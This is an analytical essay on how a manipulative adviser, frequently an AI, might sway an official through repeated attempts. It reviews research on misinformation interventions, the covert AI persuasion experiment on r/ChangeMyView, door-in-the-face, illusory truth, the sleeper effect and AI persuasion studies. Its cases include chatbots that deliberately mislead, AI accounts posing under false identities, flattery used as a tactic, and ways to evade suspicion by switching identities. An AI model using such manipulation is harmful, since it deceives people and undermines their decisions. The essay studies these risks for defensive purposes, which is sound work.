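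Subtle manipulation is harder to notice. In a pilot with 12 people, the chatbot was often so pushy that participants noticed the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. An attacker can make the same change. In the main study, participants who received no warnings still rated the chatbot's intentions 5.0 out of 7, even though it had tried to mislead them throughout the conversation.

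### What suspicion costs

Every participant in the DISARM experiment was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so distrust was always the right response. A warning system that made the official doubt everyone would also have done well in that experiment, but it would do real harm in an office, where the official hears from honest people too.

Researchers distinguish two ways people can come to believe fewer falsehoods. In the terms of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, they can improve their truth sensitivity, which is the ability to tell true information from false, or raise their acceptance threshold, which is how convincing something has to be before they accept it. Suppose the official judges claims by how plausible they seem, and true claims seem on average one standard deviation more plausible than false ones. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the official accepts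 31% of false claims and rejects 31% of true ones. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation, the official accepts only 16% of false claims but rejects half of true ones. If the official's truth sensitivity improved instead, so that the averages were two standard deviations apart, both error rates would fall to 16% with a threshold halfway between them.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used this distinction to reanalyze the trials of *Bad News*. Earlier studies had mostly looked at average ratings, which fall for false headlines whether players get better at spotting them or just become more suspicious of all headlines. According to the summary in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), the reanalysis found that in all but two cases, the game made players more likely to call headlines false without making them better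 at telling which ones were. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reached a similar conclusion with new data from Canadian students, and adds that some players may only have started using the rating scale differently.

The two exceptions are weak. In one, the true headlines were so famous that players already rated them near the top of the scale, which left little room to measure a change. In the other, a study of 1,002 people in India, all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. They found no reliable change in discrimination or general skepticism.

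Supporters of the game have responded by teaching discrimination directly. A team that included the game's creators added exercises in which players judged headlines and learned whether they were right. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' figures for 2,558 people, the game with these exercises improved discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, while the game without them brought no reliable improvement. In a later experiment with 882 people and no comparison group, discrimination improved by 0.19, and participants became slightly less inclined to reject headlines in general.

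Inoculation also doesn't have to produce general distrust. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one treatment made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It had no meaningful effect on their judgments of true statements or of false statements that argued for climate action.

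People do become more suspicious in general after several common measures against misinformation. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. A comparison group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false and three true statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

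In the United States, fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and ratings of true ones by 0.11. News coverage that gave no sense of the prevalence of misinformation lowered ratings of true statements almost as much as ratings of false ones, by 0.13 and 0.14 points. In Poland, most of the measures also lowered belief in true statements. In Hong Kong, the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

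Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of the claims people see are false. If doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one to the same degree, the fact-checks do more good than harm only where at least 23% of claims are false, and the news coverage only where at least 47% are. Hoes and colleagues argue that ordinary people see far less misinformation than that, so even a slight rise in skepticism may do more harm than good.

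There are reasons not to overstate this harm. In the American sample, fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers also chose true and false statements that seemed about equally plausible, and someone who has just learned that false stories are circulating has some reason to be less sure of an unfamiliar claim. All the American effects were gone a week later, which limits both the harm and the protection. Hoes and colleagues later published an *Author Correction* (2024) declaring funding from Meta and one author's commercial affiliation as competing interests.

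The official's problem is similar, because a manipulative adviser who wants to be trusted will tell the truth nearly all the time, as honest advisers do. Under the rule in the first formula, the official ends all contact on noticing manipulation. If each report from an honest adviser has a 1% chance of looking manipulative, the official has an 87% chance of cutting off that adviser by the two-hundredth report. A rule strict enough to stop a patient attacker can also cut the official off from most of the honest people worth listening to.

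Extra layers create the same difficulty. Suppose the official receives 1,000 reports, ten of them false. Each layer independently misses 30% of false reports, as before, and also stops 5% of true ones.

| Layers | False reports believed | True reports rejected | True reports lost for each extra false one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 50 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 97 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 141 | 71 |
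| 4 | 0.08 | 184 | 225 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 224 | 711 |

The fifth layer makes sense only if believing one false report is more than 700 times as bad as rejecting one true report. That could be true of an order to launch a missile, but is very unlikely to be true of a remark about next year's travel budget.

The official can avoid much of this harm by keeping the full set of checks for accusations that could end someone's career. Suppose 20 such accusations arrive in a year and five are false. Five layers would stop practically all the false ones and wrongly reject three or four of the 15 true ones. The official could reopen those cases if more evidence appeared. The other 980 reports would pass with an ordinary reading.

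## When a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing or helps

Suppose the official glances at the forged expense records, assumes someone in accounts made a mistake, and forgets about them. The attempt has failed, but it has given the official no new reason to doubt the adviser. An adviser who does arouse suspicion may be able to send the next accusation through someone else. A failed attempt can even help the attacker, because people who have just refused a large request sometimes agree to a smaller one, and people who doubted a claim sometimes forget why they did.

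### Attempts that nobody notices

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Users there award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider a posted opinion. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, covers comments on 1,061 posts. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament, and an account published it at least ten minutes later. After excluding posts that later disappeared from the forum, the researchers had 478 to analyze.

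| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 2.7% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had a profile of the poster | 18.0% |

The missing posts could have inflated the AI's success rates. But even if none of them had produced a delta, the AI would still have succeeded about 7% of the time, more than twice the human rate, assuming the three AI groups were about equal in size.

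About 85% of the AI comments in the analysis failed, and the failures seem not to have hurt the accounts' standing with the people they were trying to persuade. The researchers report that users never raised the concern that the comments might be AI-written. However, the forum's rules discourage such accusations, so some users may have had suspicions and kept quiet. In the CMV Mod Team's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the notice that told users about the experiment, the moderators had to assure them that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking Rule 3.

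The accounts also made claims that a reader could hardly check. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 archived comments. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of abuse. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience and only 4% to formal credentials, which are easier to check.

Reddit seems to have noticed more than its users did. Jaidka and Ahmed put the number of accounts at 34, and the moderators' notice listed only 13 as still active. Reddit had already removed the others, apparently 21, for violating its terms of service, or about one account for every 73 comments in the archive. But the moderators learned of the experiment only from the researchers.

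The 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely tried twice in the same discussion. An attacker who would settle for any target therefore lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. The experiment can't show how one poster would have reacted to a tenth attempt, which is the adviser's problem.

How often people recognize an AI depends on the setting. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports that about 75% of the people who faced GPT-4 in a live debate experiment correctly guessed that it was a machine. In a 2025 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, and they took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona.

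Recognizing the machine did not protect the debaters. Those who believed they were facing an AI changed their opinions more, although agreeing with an opponent may have made them more willing to believe it was an AI than a human rival.

Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not help much either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Among those warned in advance, belief still fell by 9.1 points, or 0.46 standard deviations. That was about 1.8 points less than in the standard conversation, a difference small enough to be chance. Telling the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned argument reduced the effect far more, by about 7.2 points.

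But someone who knows that a speaker wants to persuade has no reason to reject good evidence. The adviser is at risk only if the official notices deceit, and people are much worse at that. Without warnings, participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment thought well of a chatbot that misled them throughout. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment were told to think critically because the adviser might be wrong, but they still could not tell error from deception. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across those experiments, and it contains no factual claim for the official to check.

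### Coming back as somebody else

Suppose each of the adviser's attempts has a 2% chance of working, and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the plot to the official. If exposure ends all contact, the adviser eventually succeeds 17% of the time. Suppose instead that the adviser can return through a new voice, and only one exposure in ten also discredits the next voice. The chance of eventual success then rises to 67% if each new voice is as persuasive as the adviser was, or to 29% if the new voices are strangers whose attempts work only a tenth as often.

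A new name therefore helps, but it comes without the old one's reputation and may even start with a worse one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that where anyone can start again under a new name, it makes sense to distrust all newcomers until they have earned some trust. Honest newcomers are then distrusted because of the dishonest ones. An official who applies this rule to accusations from strangers is protected without having to connect the new name to the old one.

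There is little evidence on when suspicion follows an attacker from one identity to the next. In Darke and Ritchie's experiments, suspicion spread from one advertiser to others, and Richardson and others found that it spread from one algorithm to unrelated ones. In both cases, people could see what the sources had in common. An official approached by an attacker who poses first as an adviser and then as a worried constituent sees no such similarity, so these experiments give little reason to expect the official's suspicion to carry over.

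The Reddit accounts had something in common too, but a user who met one of them in one discussion could not easily see it. A platform can compare the timing, network addresses and posting habits of thousands of accounts. More simply, an office can refuse to act on an accusation until it has confirmed who is making it. An adviser using many names then needs many people, or forged identities good enough to pass that check.

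### When a refusal helps the next request

In the door-in-the-face technique, the first attempt is meant to fail. Someone makes a request so large that the other person will almost certainly refuse, then asks for something smaller. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counseling young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed, compared with 17% of students who had heard only the smaller request.

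Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and found agreement rates of 51% with the technique and 34% without it. The technique worked again, but the gap was half as large as in 1975 because more people agreed without it. SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* treats the result as a sign that at least some classic findings hold across decades and cultures.

Other studies have found smaller effects on average. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people agreeing to the request (89 comparisons), and 0.08 between using it and people then doing what they had agreed to (53 comparisons). If half of all people agreed overall, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57% agreed after refusing a larger request and 43% agreed without one. A correlation of 0.08 would mean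 54% and 46%.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, an earlier meta-analysis, found that the door-in-the-face technique needed a cause that benefits others and only a brief delay between the two requests. The technique can also backfire. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 people, in which people who tended to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to grant a small request after turning down an extreme one. When the researchers made the small request without the extreme one first, a high percentage of both groups agreed.

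The usual explanation is that the second request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. If so, the tactic should work only when the same person makes both requests. Cialdini and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with about 20 students in each group. When the same person made both requests, 56% agreed to the smaller one. Among students who heard only the smaller request, 32% agreed. When a different person made the smaller request after the refusal, only 11% agreed. With groups this small, the gap between 32% and 11% could be chance, but changing the person removed the benefit.

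The adviser therefore can't easily combine this technique with a change of identity. An adviser who demands the colleague's dismissal, and then asks only to leave the colleague out of tomorrow's meeting, may get the second request because the first was refused. But the official now knows what the adviser wants, and so has a reason to look harder at the next accusation. That problem hardly arises when a stranger asks someone to spend an afternoon at the zoo.

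### When resistance fails or fades

Tormala and Petty found that people who resist strong arguments can become surer of their original view. In 2004, Derek Rucker and Richard Petty studied what happens when resistance fails. They gave people a message with strong arguments and told some to look for faults in it. Those who looked and found none were no more persuaded than the others, but they were more certain of their new attitude. They seem to have reasoned that the message must be sound because they had tried to find faults in it and couldn't.

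In that experiment the persuasion worked and the defense failed. The result still matters to the official, because it means that a check the forgery passes can be worse than no check. An official who spends an evening looking for errors in well-forged records and finds none may believe the accusation more firmly than one who took the adviser's word. That extra certainty could keep the official believing it even after the colleague denies it. Phoning the colleague first would be safer, because it brings in information that the forger did not choose.

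Repetition can reduce doubt without any argument, because people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put its size at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Knowledge doesn't reliably prevent it. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements people knew to be false, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

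In the earlier example, an official who judges claims by how plausible they seem accepted 31% of false claims. If having heard each false claim before made it seem 0.4 standard deviations more plausible, the official would accept 46%.

The benefit of repetition is limited. Most of the gain comes from the second hearing, so the fiftieth mention of the colleague's disloyalty adds little. The effect is also much smaller after a month. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that repetition made false news headlines more believable even when they were labeled as disputed by fact-checkers, but it had no effect on a statement as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square." Repetition also stops helping whole arguments sooner than it does short statements. When John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played people the same message one, three or five times in 1979, agreement rose and then fell as listeners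 began to find fault with it.

Most of these experiments used trivia or headlines about strangers. Repetition should increase belief in a rumor about a longtime colleague less than belief in an unfamiliar headline, but more than belief in the claim that the Earth is square. The increase should be larger for "the colleague has been distracted lately" than for "the colleague is selling secrets."

Suspicion of a source can also fade faster than the source's message. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. One article, on whether nuclear submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the articles produced a net change of opinion of about 23% when the source was trusted and under 10% when it was not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared,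 partly because opinion had shifted toward the articles attributed to distrusted sources. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accusation raises the official's belief in the colleague's disloyalty by 20 points, and that this effect shrinks by 10% a week. The official then learns that the adviser wants the colleague's job, which lowers the belief by 18 points, but this reduction shrinks by 30% a week.

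| Weeks since the accusation | Effect of the accusation | Effect of the suspicion | Net change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20.0 | −18.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +16.2 | −8.8 | +7.4 |
| 4 | +13.1 | −4.3 | +8.8 |
| 8 | +8.6 | −1.0 | +7.6 |
| 12 | +5.6 | −0.2 | +5.4 |

The attempt appears to fail on the first day and is most effective about a month later. Even then, it has less effect than the accusation alone would have had at the start.

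The sleeper effect was hard to reproduce for decades. A 2004 meta-analysis by G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found it mainly when both the message and the reason to doubt it had a strong effect at first. It was also stronger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason to doubt it only afterward. An official who knows from the start that the adviser is a rival is therefore safer than one who finds out the next day.

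The idea that resisting exhausts people has much weaker support. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In 2007, Christian Wheeler and colleagues applied the idea to persuasion and found that people who had just done a demanding task argued less against a weak case for compulsory exams and were more persuaded by it. If resisting is also demanding, each failed attempt would make the official easier to persuade the next time.

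In 2010, a meta-analysis put the average effect of depletion at 0.62 standard deviations. Large replications then found effects of only 0.04 in 2016, with 23 laboratories and more than 2,100 people, and 0.06 in 2021, with 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 people. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The replications tested self-control after tasks lasting minutes, so they don't rule out that weeks of pressure or lost sleep would weaken somebody. But they remove the main experimental reason for thinking that resisting one appeal makes a person less able to resist the next.

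The little evidence on repeated exposure to AI arguments suggests that people tend to keep their views. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) followed people over several conversations and found that their convictions tended to stay near where they started. People who trusted AI more were more likely to change their opinions, so the finding is less reassuring for an official who depends on an AI every day.

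### Arguing less with a machine

An official may also argue less when the adviser is an AI. In Tomaino's studies, a language model wrote all the replies, but people changed their minds more when they believed their partner was an AI. They also openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino and a co-author, Jung, think people argue partly for the satisfaction of changing someone's mind, and that people see little chance of doing so with a machine. Three results fit this explanation. Participants argued more when they learned that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave them the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a single message that they couldn't answer, the AI label no longer helped.

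The third result may explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that labels on AI-written policy messages made no detectable difference, since their readers couldn't reply either. It doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' result, because people talked with their chatbot about immigration and the label still made no difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a seemingly similar result, in which conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognized the AI as an AI. Tomaino gives no figure for the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much an official should worry.

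Less arguing could also mean that an AI loses less when it fails to persuade someone. People who argue back produce reasons they can use again, and they notice that they have resisted, which is what made Tormala and Petty's students more certain. An official who listens politely to an AI's accusation and isn't convinced may do neither. Tomaino's studies don't include a second attempt, so this is a guess, but researchers could test it by having the same chatbot try again a week later.

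### From small favors to a colleague's career

Door-in-the-face is the only one of these effects that researchers have studied mainly through requests, and most of the requests were for small favors to a good cause. Even in those studies, the effect was weaker on what people did than on what they said they would do. The other effects concern beliefs, and changing those beliefs had almost no consequences for the people involved. Users who award a delta on r/ChangeMyView don't commit to doing anything, and they may have only modified their opinion rather than reversed it.

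Beliefs can still change a lot under these conditions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various kinds of human persuaders. However, none of the participants then had to dismiss a colleague because of their new view.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s come closer to a high-stakes decision, and they involved repeated attempts on one person. Participants believed they were giving another man painful electric shocks. When they hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with up to four scripted prompts, and in the best-known version 65% continued to the highest voltage. An initial refusal was often not final. But when Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009, everyone who heard the last and strongest prompt, that they had no other choice,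 refused to continue. Those people had already refused several times, so they may have been the most determined. Their refusals still fit the evidence on reactance better than the idea that persistence wears people down.

High stakes usually make people think harder and take longer, which should protect the official from some of these effects more than others. Delay weakens door-in-the-face, and an official who cares about the outcome is more likely to argue with an AI. Careful thought gives less protection against the sleeper effect, which is stronger in people who think about the message. It also gives less protection against the extra certainty that follows a failed search for flaws. A waiting period could help the adviser if it lasts long enough for the official to forget why the accusation seemed doubtful. The official can prevent that by writing the reason in the file and rereading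 it before deciding.
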